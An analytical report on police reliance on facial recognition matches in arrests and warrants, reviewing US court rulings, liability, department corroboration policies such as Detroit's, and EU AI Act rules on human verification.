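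A valid-looking warrant usually defeats a claim of false arrest. To overcome it, the plaintiff must show, much as under the *Franks* test, that the officer obtained the warrant with deliberately or recklessly false or misleading statements, and that there was no probable cause without them. Meredith found that most of Kilmer's complaint described the crime, not who had committed it. Only the "investigative tools" and the supposed resemblance connected Osorio to the bank. Kilmer relied on a face match without further investigation, although the department's own policy had warned him that a match was only a lead and couldn't establish probable cause by itself.

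Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that an officer doesn't make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the unverified information came from an FBI file. He thought failing to check the FBI's work was materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

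Kilmer's other defence was qualified immunity from damages, which officers lose if they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Courts often look for an earlier case with similar facts, which favours officers who use new technology, because the first person harmed by a new tool can rarely cite such a case. Kilmer argued that no court had declared it unconstitutional to rely only on facial recognition for probable cause.

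Meredith replied that Osorio didn't need a case about facial recognition. Earlier rulings already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements. He added that the violation was obvious enough to defeat immunity even without those rulings.

Meredith illustrated this with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. In his example, a detective investigating a bank robbery walks down the street consulting the ball about each passer-by. The ball gives a negative answer for the first person, but for the second it shows a message that he can rely on it. The detective then asks for an arrest warrant and swears that he used "investigative tools". Meredith wrote that any reasonable officer would know he had more work to do.

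Meredith's point was that trusting facial recognition without question is much the same mistake as trusting the toy. He conceded that the software is probably more reliable, and the analogy is unfair as a comparison of accuracy. It works even better as a criticism of the complaint's wording, because a judge who reads "investigative tools" can't tell whether the detective used good software, bad software or a toy.

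The ruling may be less helpful to someone who looks a lot like the culprit. Kilmer claimed to have compared the pictures, but the obvious differences between the men undermined that comparison. A detective who compared two very similar faces, honestly described the face search and still identified the wrong man would be in a much stronger position.

Meredith also had to assume that the facts in Osorio's complaint were true. Later in the case, Kilmer may produce evidence that he did more than the complaint alleges, and he could still get immunity. A federal trial judge's ruling also does not bind any other court. Lawyers in other states can quote Meredith's reasoning, but judges there can ignore it if they find it unconvincing.

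### *State v. Tolbert*

Police arrested an innocent man in the Kentucky case, while police in the Cleveland case found a gun that prosecutors say was the murder weapon. The downside of excluding evidence is therefore much easier to see in Cleveland.

On the evening of 14 February 2024, a man shot Blake Story twice on a Cleveland street. Story walked home and died. A camera recorded the shooting, but according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the picture wasn't clear enough for police to identify anyone. Detectives did see the gunman run towards a block of flats at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, they watched a live camera there and saw a man go to a nearby shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's.

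The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence between police agencies. Its staff ran a search with Clearview AI's software and told the detectives that Qeyeon Tolbert was a "likely match". The detectives learned that he was on parole and apparently registered at Apartment 1 in the same building.

Detective Michael Legg then applied for a warrant to search the apartment. He wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect. According to the ACLU, he left out three facts that he knew:

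- The identification came from a face search.
- The search had returned at least eight candidate photos, showing more than one person.
- The report carried a warning that results were only leads, which investigators had to verify independently.

A judge signed the warrant that day. The next day, police searched the apartment, found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury indicted him on 13 counts.

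In January 2025, the trial judge *suppressed* the evidence, so prosecutors couldn't use it at trial. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant. He said that if Legg had told the issuing judge that the source of the information admitted it was unreliable, that would have raised "a red flag". He also objected to the affidavit's mention of Tolbert's parole, which he called "a little poison". After the ruling, prosecutors said they couldn't obtain a murder conviction, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

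The state appealed, and in September 2025 a three-judge panel reversed the decision. Calabrese explained for the panel that the trial judge had never decided whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough. The panel sent the case back for those findings and didn't rule on whether there was probable cause.

The trial court then evidently suppressed the evidence again, because by April 2026 the state was appealing another suppression order. No decision on that second appeal appears to have been reported. Ohio's appeals court has so far decided only that the trial judge skipped some steps, though people often cite *Tolbert* as a ruling against facial recognition.

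Prosecutors argue that the match was one part of a larger investigation and that traditional detective work supported it, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. They say the sentence about the fusion center had no bearing on probable cause, because police had seen the suspect use a front door that leads only to Apartment 1. That would be a strong argument if Legg had said so in the affidavit, but he described the front door without saying that it opened straight into Apartment 1. The affidavit called the building a three-storey block with several units, so without Tolbert's name, a judge had little reason to choose that apartment.

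The defence has a weaker argument based on the fusion center's warning, which also barred police from using the results in "any court filing". The trial court held that this covers a warrant application. But judges routinely accept hearsay in warrant applications that they would exclude at trial, and it is odd to let a standard disclaimer limit what a judge may consider. The ACLU and its allies say suppression doesn't depend on that point. They argue that Legg presented a tentative lead as a definite identification. They compare this to a Pennsylvania case in which an officer swore that a witness had "recognized" a suspect, although the witness had said only that he looked "an awful lot like" the attacker. A federal court found the officer's wording misleading.

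Ohio also has its own rule about hidden inferences, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015). A detective knew a suspect had looked up someone's address in court records. He assumed the man had used his computer to do this online, and got a warrant to search it without telling the judge that this was an assumption. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the evidence must be excluded. Under the rule, a hidden inference matters more if it is directly relevant to probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complicated.

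According to the ACLU's brief, if an officer hid a significant inference deliberately or with conscious indifference, Ohio courts suppress the evidence without asking whether the rest of the affidavit was enough to justify the warrant. If the officer was only negligent, the court removes the inference from the affidavit, adds the missing facts and reconsiders it. Ohio can therefore be stricter than *Franks*, under which a warrant survives if the remaining evidence is strong enough.

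A candid affidavit might well have succeeded in Cleveland. Clearview's software compares faces without considering addresses, so if one of its candidates turned out to live in the building that detectives had been watching, that would be good corroboration, much like the parking camera that recorded Marsh's car. Tolbert's lawyers dispute that the official record showed him at Apartment 1, and the judge would still have had to decide whether the man in the shop was the gunman. But Legg could have explained all this in three or four sentences, and he may have lost the evidence he found because he reduced it to "an identification".

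In *State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota judge excluded facial recognition evidence as unreliable but let the prosecution continue, because an independent tip had also identified Gerald Archambault and was enough for probable cause. Police investigating the theft of a television from a Saint Paul clinic had run a face search that returned 20 booking photos. An analyst picked out Archambault as a possible match but didn't keep the search results.

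Suppressing evidence punishes the police by helping a defendant who may be guilty. Since *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts have therefore generally allowed evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith, but not if the officer misled the judge with deliberate or reckless falsehoods. Suppression can't help Osorio because police found nothing to exclude, so he has to sue.

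### Who pays for a wrongful arrest

The judge who signs a bad warrant is almost never liable, since American judges have absolute immunity for their judicial decisions. The officer who applied for the warrant can be liable, even though a judge approved it. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer loses immunity if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the affidavit didn't establish probable cause.

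Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff suing a city must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, not just that the city employs the officer. Poor training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. This is hard to prove, though cities can't claim qualified immunity.

Jason Killinger's lawsuit in Reno is a relatively strong example of a case for city liability, because the arresting officer testified that arrests based on businesses' face matches were customary. According to Biometric Update, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, argue that the city is liable because it didn't teach officers what a similarity score means.

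A written policy can therefore protect a city while exposing its officers to liability. Florence's policy helped Osorio show that Kilmer should have known better. If Osorio had also sued the city, the city could have cited the same policy and said that Kilmer broke it. Fargo had no such policy, so Angela Lipps's lawyers can more easily blame the city. Protecting cities that have a policy seems to be the right incentive if they also provide training and check that officers follow the rules. If nobody enforces the policy, it still protects the city, and the detective becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

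The agency that ran the search may be harder to hold responsible. A West Fargo investigator ran the search in the Lipps case, but Lipps is suing Fargo and its detective, according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. The searching agency can usually answer that it supplied only a lead and someone else decided to make the arrest. That defence is good if the agency sent all the candidates, the image it had searched and a clear warning. It is much weaker if the agency sent one name and a percentage, because it left out information the detective needed to judge the match.

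A private business that runs its own search can also face claims. Killinger and the Reno casino settled his claim without a ruling on whether the casino was at fault.

Selling software to the police doesn't normally make a vendor liable under Section 1983, which applies to people who act with state authority. A claim for negligence or a defective product would have to show that the software caused the arrest, even though an officer made the decision and the vendor had warned against relying on the result alone. Clearview, for example, can cite its statement that its system is "neither designed, nor intended" to be the only basis for establishing someone's identity.

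Dividing liability according to who could have prevented the mistake would be fairer. The vendor would be liable for misleading accuracy claims, the searching agency for withholding candidates, the detective for failing to investigate, and the city for tolerating these failures. American law only partly divides liability this way. Cities usually pay the damages awarded against their officers, so taxpayers may bear most of the cost whichever defendant loses.

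### AI in the judge's office

Some judges use AI in their own work, mainly for research and drafting. In a 2024 insurance case about a trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means. In October 2025, two federal trial judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors. None of these cases involved deciding on a warrant, and no American court is publicly known to let AI make that decision.

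Three-minute reviews might make such a tool attractive. A program could check every application for an identification with no stated source, or an apartment number that nothing in the affidavit supports. It might have flagged both "investigative tools" and Apartment 1. A court could test the program fairly easily by running it on old applications and asking experienced judges to review a random sample, including ones the program hadn't flagged.

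A judge who sees no flags may stop reading. A program that summarised the affidavit would be worse, because it could omit a phrase that should have prompted a question. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948, in a passage quoted by de Figueiredo and colleagues, that the Fourth Amendment requires a "neutral and detached magistrate" to draw inferences from the evidence, instead of the officer investigating the crime. If Meredith is right that a detective can't delegate the judgment of probable cause to AI, a magistrate presumably can't either.

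## American rules on AI leads, and whether police follow them

Because a judge may spend only three minutes on a warrant application, it matters a lot what police must do with an AI lead before they apply. These requirements vary widely across the United States. More than a dozen states have laws on facial recognition, drones or licence plate readers, but The Spokesman-Review found no consistent national framework. Some departments write their own rules and others have none. Nearly all the detailed rules concern face searches, although California and Utah also regulate AI-drafted reports.

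### Corroboration before an arrest

Detroit has some of the strictest rules of any police department that still runs face searches. They come from its settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers wrongly arrested in 2020. Under the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), an arrest or a request for an arrest warrant "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence", and a face match plus a witness's choice from a line-up isn't enough.

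The settlement also requires a supervisor to make sure, before a witness sees a photo line-up, that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Without that evidence, the ACLU (2024) explained, police would be creating "a rigged lineup". The line-up can't include a photograph that came from the face search. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that software suggested anyone.

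The witness must also have seen the offender in person. That rule alone would have prevented the line-up in Williams's case. According to BridgeDetroit, the shop employee who picked him hadn't been there during the theft and relied on the surveillance video.

A Detroit detective couldn't have run a face search for the drill thief, because the department allows searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious kind of home invasion. The rule protects people partly by excluding shoplifting, which is what police in suburban Ohio mostly use the software for.

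A Detroit officer who breaks the rules faces dismissal. The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and until then the department may not propose weakening it. But only the parties can ask the court to act, so someone whom Detroit police wrongly arrested next year would have to file a new lawsuit.

Kentucky's approach is looser because police departments don't have to adopt the state's model policy. State law requires them to have some policy and send it to the state before they use the technology. Under the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023), a match "does not establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant". This includes search warrants, while Detroit's corroboration clause mentions only arrests and arrest warrants.

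Other policies can differ a lot from Detroit's. A 2025 template on the Kentucky League of Cities' website also requires corroboration, but its examples of corroboration include "eyewitness identification procedures". A detective following that template could put Daniel Marsh in a line-up, get a positive identification from the store manager and consider the match corroborated. Under Detroit's policy, that evidence would not be enough for a case.

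The template also includes a disclaimer that the policy doesn't create a higher duty of care in civil claims and that a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. The disclaimer may not help officers much, because Judge Meredith treated Florence's policy as evidence of what its detective knew.

Maryland passed a law on facial recognition in 2024. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland says his group told legislators at the time that the law needed to specify what further investigation police must carry out after a match. He blames the state's "unwillingness" to do so for Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). Police arrested her in 2021, so a better law in 2024 would have come too late for her. But he is right that the law should specify what police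 must do. Without a definition of corroboration, some officers will think it is enough to compare two photographs, as the detective in her case did.

### Telling judges and defendants

In Detroit, the unit that runs the facial recognition search writes a lead report, which "must be attached to any request for a warrant" for the person it names, so a judge should not have to guess what "investigative tools" means. The report shows the original image and any edited version, and lists anything that might make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a covered face. It also includes a warning that a result "will always be false" if the culprit has no photo in the database.

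The report must also disclose how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. If the database has six pictures of Marsh and the software returned only one, the resemblance may be due more to the angle of that picture than to his face. The form doesn't require the identities of the other candidates, which a defence lawyer would want to know.

The settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers about the search, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In January 2025, The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted only seven states whose laws explicitly required disclosure. Washington, Colorado and Maryland have such laws, and New Jersey's Supreme Court has since ordered disclosure in the Tybear Miles case. Elsewhere, defendants mostly depend on prosecutors' general duty to hand over evidence that might help the defence,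 and a prosecutor may not think a face match helps.

Disclosure to the defence also comes late. A defendant who learns about the search a month before trial has already been arrested and may have spent months in jail. A defendant who pleads guilty early may never learn of it. Attaching the report to the warrant request is better because it shows the weaknesses of the match to someone who can still prevent the arrest.

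### Permission, bans and civilian boards

In most places, police don't need permission from anyone outside their department to run a face search. Detroit requires "reasonable suspicion" that the search will produce relevant information, but the department's own intelligence unit decides whether a request qualifies.

A few states require a judge's approval for some searches. In Massachusetts, police generally need a court order, which requires them to show that the information would be relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. Washington requires a warrant to track a person live or continuously, except in emergencies, but not to run an ordinary search with a still image. A court order mainly helps someone like Marsh by creating a record of the search outside the police department. It doesn't make the match any more accurate.

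Even Detroit bans live use of facial recognition and use on mobile devices ("Members shall not use mobile Facial Recognition"). San Francisco's broader ordinance bars city departments from using the technology or information obtained from it. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* that Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest in Florida also lists Minneapolis and Vermont among the places with bans. Vermont's ban has an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. Maine also forbids most government use, but lets police request a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed a serious crime.

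Milwaukee's police department has also stopped using facial recognition, but cases that involved it are still going through the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice*). Defendants in those cases still need to know how police found them.

Outside oversight usually requires the police to publish information and a separate body to review it. In Detroit, the police "shall provide a weekly report to the Board of Police Commissioners", a civilian body that must also approve any change to the policy. New York's POST Act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool, and an inspector general checks compliance. Local Law 55 of 2025 added annual audits and a duty to keep both the original and any altered version of a photograph. The NYPD had rejected similar recommendations in 2022, according to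 Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

### Federal agencies

The main federal rule on government AI is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies such as the FBI and ICE, but not city or state police. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights. Agencies must test such systems, assess their effects, train the people who use them and arrange human oversight. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

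An agency could use the phrase "principal basis" to argue that the safeguards don't apply, because a face match was only a lead and the agent's own inquiries were the principal basis for the arrest. Whether that was true would depend on how much the agent had investigated, a question that also comes up in nearly every wrongful arrest.

Congress hasn't filled the gap in the rules. In October 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill, not yet law, that would stop federal agencies from using licence plate readers without specific authority from Congress. It would also restrict federal money for state and local governments that use them.

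### Does the search itself need a warrant?

All of these rules concern what police do with a search result. Whether police need a warrant to run the search is a separate constitutional question. Two decisions from 2026 are relevant to it, though neither involved facial recognition.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union obtained a *geofence warrant*, which asks a company such as Google which phones were near a place at a certain time. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in 2018 that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location data from a phone company. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the question in *Chatrie* was whether getting a few hours of data was also a search. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it was.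 Justice Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that Okello Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

The ruling means police generally need a valid warrant for this kind of data, but it doesn't settle whether a geofence warrant is valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was supported by probable cause and specific enough.

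A federal judge in Oklahoma then extended the reasoning to cars in *United States v. Kyle*. A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed a rented Mazda with California plates and looked it up in two licence plate databases before he had seen the driver do anything particularly suspicious. The databases returned more than 50 sightings of the car over about 30 days. He then stopped the driver for a traffic offence, gave her a warning and, when she refused to let him search the car, kept her there to wait for a drug dog. Police found methamphetamine, 91 pounds of it according to the charge.

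Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence. She held that collecting a month of someone's movements without a warrant or probable cause violated the Fourth Amendment, but acknowledged that "nearly every court examining the issue to date" had ruled the opposite way, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment*. Flock, whose database Alaniz used, expects an appeal. Hill also held that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the stop, so Kyle might have won even if the database search had been lawful. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't require a warrant for every plate lookup, as Police1 stressed. In *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, a federal appeals court is considering a broader challenge to the collection and storage of plate data itself.

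Comparing one still with a mugshot database looks very different from what Alaniz did, because it suggests who a man is rather than showing where he has been for a month. Hill's reasoning would fit much better if police used software to find every appearance of Marsh's face on a city's cameras since the summer.

These rulings may matter more for corroboration. Detroit's form for recording further investigation has a box for phone records obtained with a warrant. The detective needs probable cause to get that warrant, and a face match alone doesn't establish it. She must first gather evidence that doesn't require a warrant, such as footage from the store's own cameras, a call to Marsh's employer or a single plate sighting on the evening of the theft. Police often skip these steps. According to Dillon's lawsuit, for example, officers never checked the restaurant's ordering records, although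 the manager had described the offender as a regular.

### What the Washington Post found

The best evidence on whether police follow their own corroboration rules is the Post's investigation, published in January 2025. The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which the software had led to arrests. Seventeen of those 40 gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software even though police had no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this contradicted the department's own policy.

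Fifteen out of 23 is an alarming 65%, but the sample includes only departments that kept detailed records and agreed to share them. The figure is the share of departments that broke the rule, not the share of arrests in which they broke it, and someone arrested without corroboration may still be the right person. The Post found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One of those people pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were pending.

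Even if every department with missing or unclear records had corroborated every match, 15 of the 75 departments, or one in five, would still not have done so. In one police report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

Some departments told the Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor for Florence, said, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." Common sense is a poor guide to matching faces, since experienced passport staff did no better than students at choosing a match from a list of lookalikes.

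The case of Christopher Gatlin shows that a written warning may not stop police from relying on a face search alone. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury. Detective Matthew Shute ran a face search on a blurry still of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask. Under the city's policy, search results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Shute still built a case against Gatlin, although nothing but the search result connected him to the platform.

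Eight months after the attack, police showed Feldman a line-up. He told them he remembered very little. Body-camera video shows him putting Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointing to another man. He then became unsure. A second detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and Feldman picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint, which said only that Gatlin "has been identified".

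Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching the video, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute in court whether he considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute said, "I do not." Detroit's current rules would have barred the line-up, because police had no independent reason to suspect Gatlin.

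In 2024, Armando Aguilar told a US Senate subcommittee that Miami police detectives must corroborate every facial recognition match. In July of that year, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau, believing he had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the same day. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him, but he spent three days in jail. The department opened an internal investigation.

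### No rule, no penalty, or another agency's software

Police can rely on a facial recognition match alone for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Cleveland's police had no facial recognition policy when they searched Qeyeon Tolbert's flat, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, and Fargo had no formal written one when its officers pursued Angela Lipps. The remedy in such departments is to write a policy, because detectives there have no rule to break.

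St. Louis and Miami had rules but seem to have lacked a reliable consequence for ignoring them. A stronger warning would probably do little in a department like that. Requiring a commander to sign the corroborating evidence before any arrest, as Detroit does, and disciplining anyone who skips the step would work better.

Penalties can work if somebody looks for violations. An internal audit in Lufkin, Texas, found suspicious activity by an officer, Zachary Klein, who had been using police databases to look up his former girlfriend and her relatives. Investigators reportedly found more than 25,000 instances of misuse, and in September 2026 he pleaded guilty to 100 counts and received five years in prison. Searching for personal reasons, as Klein did, is much easier to condemn than a detective's haste. But the audit could detect his searches only because the system had logged each one.

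An officer can also get around a rule by asking someone else to run the search. The NYPD, for example, allows searches only of arrest and parole photographs. In 2024, one of its detectives was trying to identify a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli protester at Columbia University. He emailed a fire marshal (an investigator at the city's fire department) who had access to Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the internet.

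The marshal's search led to pictures of Zuhdi Ahmed, a student, at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation. The marshal offered to get a driving licence photo if the detective could find a name. The detective sent a name, a date of birth and a licence number, and the marshal replied "Bingo", according to a complaint by the Legal Aid Society (2025). After the arrest, the marshal wrote, "Good work. Glad you grabbed him."

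In June 2025, Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case. She wrote that these steps "clearly contravene official NYPD policy" and that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". The case is about whether a limit on police power has any effect if a detective can avoid it by email. Nobody has suggested that the software identified the wrong student.

Legal Aid's complaint prompted an investigation by the city's inspector general, whose November 2026 report covered a much larger operation. The NYPD's main facial recognition unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Separately, the intelligence bureau made 98 requests for outside searches over two years, all to US Customs and Border Protection. The records contained no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. About a third of the Intelligence Division's own searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor,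 though the inspector general noted that the written requirement was ambiguous.

Cities with bans have the same problem. Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of a Washington Post series. Austin police told the Post they would review the cases. San Francisco's ban already covers information that comes from facial recognition, so stronger wording wouldn't help much there. It would be more practical to require the agency running the search to check the requesting department's rules and log who asked. Kentucky's model policy does part of this by letting a department share results only after the other agency confirms in writing that its use meets the same standards.

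Fargo's police department probably wasn't trying to evade the rules when it relied on West Fargo's software. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Fargo's then police chief said the department's leaders hadn't known about the software and "would not have allowed that to be used". A log of requests to other agencies would have helped in Fargo too.

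### Detroit since the settlement

Detroit police made 115 requests for face searches in 2020, and 60% produced a possible match. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, and one of the nine produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches that violated policy in 2025. Victoria Camille, a member of the civilian board, told BridgeDetroit that police should reserve the technology "for the last resort". Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who represented Williams, called the city's rules "best-in-the-nation", though he would prefer no searches at all.

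However, the count of zero violations comes from the department itself. The weekly report lists race and gender, so the board knows that all nine people in the images the department searched in 2025 were black men. But the report doesn't list arrests or the evidence that supported them. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many face searches led to an arrest or conviction.

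The settlement also required an audit of every case from 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or arrest warrant followed a face match. Auditors had to record whether police had used a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If police had none, the department had to notify the prosecutor. A spokesperson said in 2026 that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings. The audit could reveal wrongful arrests that nobody knows about, but it can't show whether the new rules work because it covers only cases from before the settlement.

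Detroit's police can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches. The Detroit department says its reports to the board include these searches. BridgeDetroit tried to check this by requesting the state's own count, and the state police said the records would cost $1,000.

### Records that would show whether the rules work

Detroit already has a form for recording most of the important information. On the last page, detectives mark the evidence they found after the match, such as DNA, fingerprints, phone records or witness statements. Two commanders then tick "approved" or "denied" before any arrest or warrant request. If the department published yearly counts of these entries, the public could see how often a match led to nothing, what officers accepted as corroboration, and whether commanders ever refused a request. If commanders had approved every request for three years, the department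 would need to explain why.

The department would also have to record the outcome of each case and the date it obtained each piece of evidence, since evidence found after the arrest couldn't have justified it. It should keep these records much longer than it has to now. Detroit's directive requires an audit trail to be kept for at least one year, but the public didn't learn of Gatlin's arrest for more than three.

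Wrongful arrests need to be counted per lead rather than in total. Detroit would have had fewer of them after 2023 even if the corroboration rule had done nothing, because its police nearly stopped running searches with the software. That may be a good result, but it might leave more crimes unsolved, and a department could get the same drop in wrongful arrests by cancelling its software.

No single city is likely to produce enough leads to show convincingly whether a corroboration rule prevents wrongful arrests. Suppose that one lead in 50 would end in a wrongful arrest without the rule. Even if the rule had no effect, a department that adopted it would have a 36% chance of seeing no wrongful arrests in its next 50 leads. It would take about 150 leads without a wrongful arrest to bring that chance down to 5%. At its 2025 rate of one lead a year, Detroit would need about 150 years to produce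 that many.

States could pool the records of many departments instead. The most useful comparison would be between places that accept a line-up as corroboration and those that don't, because the written rules differ most on this point. Kentucky already requires every department that uses facial recognition to send the state its policy, and the state could also ask for the results.

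## European, British and Australian rules on human verification

Under Detroit's rules, police need evidence besides the face match before they arrest anyone. European law mostly takes a different approach, barring police from basing certain decisions "solely" on an AI system's output. Its effect depends largely on how involved a person must be before a decision no longer counts as based "solely" on that output. British law has a similar test, while police in Western Australia have adopted a rule closer to Detroit's.

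### Predicting crime from a profile

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and attaches duties to others, which it classes as *high-risk*. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by *profiling* them (using software to evaluate them from personal data) or by assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

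Suppose the drill theft had happened in Lyon. The French police couldn't use a program that rated Daniel Marsh a likely thief because of his age, his debts and his neighbourhood. If a parking camera had recorded his car outside the store, they could use software to help them assess his part in the theft. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of which streets will have burglaries, because they aren't about a particular person.

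The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that any element added to a profile must be real, substantial and meaningful for the score to no longer rest "solely" on profiling. Under this reading, a vendor could not escape the ban by adding one trivial fact. The reading is sensible, but the guidelines are non-binding, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes, and a court could interpret the ban more narrowly.

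### Live cameras

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in serious crimes. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a suspect's offence must be listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

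The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary theft. So police in the EU couldn't use live cameras to look for Marsh, even with a warrant for his arrest. London's police don't have to follow such a list.

Paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article 5 set the conditions:

- Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for, within limits on time and place. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system (5(2)).
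- A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data (5(3)).
- Police must notify the national regulators of each use (5(4)).
- None of this is available unless the country has passed its own law allowing it, and that law may be stricter (5(5)).
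- National regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures (5(6) and 5(7)).

This is much more than an American officer needs to run a face search in most places. But the judge approves the operation before the cameras are on and can't know whom they will flag, so an officer still has to decide whether the man walking past is the one on the list. For that step, the Act provides only that police may not take a decision with an "adverse legal effect" based solely on the system's output, a limit that the European Commission's *Recital 35* repeats. An arrest clearly has such an effect, though a two-minute conversation on the pavement may not.

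The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that these restrictions on police rest partly on the EU's data protection powers. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs in this area, so the restrictions don't fully bind them.

### Stored images and a second reviewer

Article 26(10) covers searches of stored images, which led to most of the wrongful arrests in this report. Police who run such a search for a suspect or a convicted person must get approval beforehand, or request it within 48 hours, from a judge or another authority whose decisions a court can review. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and they may not take an adverse decision based solely on the result, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)*.

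However, police don't need approval for the *initial identification* of a possible suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The still from the hardware store seems to be such a fact, so the detective could run the search that produced Marsh's name without asking anyone. She would need approval to look for him later in stored footage from cameras across the city. This makes some sense for protecting privacy, since tracking a known person reveals more about him than putting a name to a face does. But for preventing wrongful arrests, approval seems more necessary at the initial identification, because Robert Williams, Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps all went to jail after one.

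Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that identify people remotely to design them so that nobody acts on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained, by treating the requirement as disproportionate.

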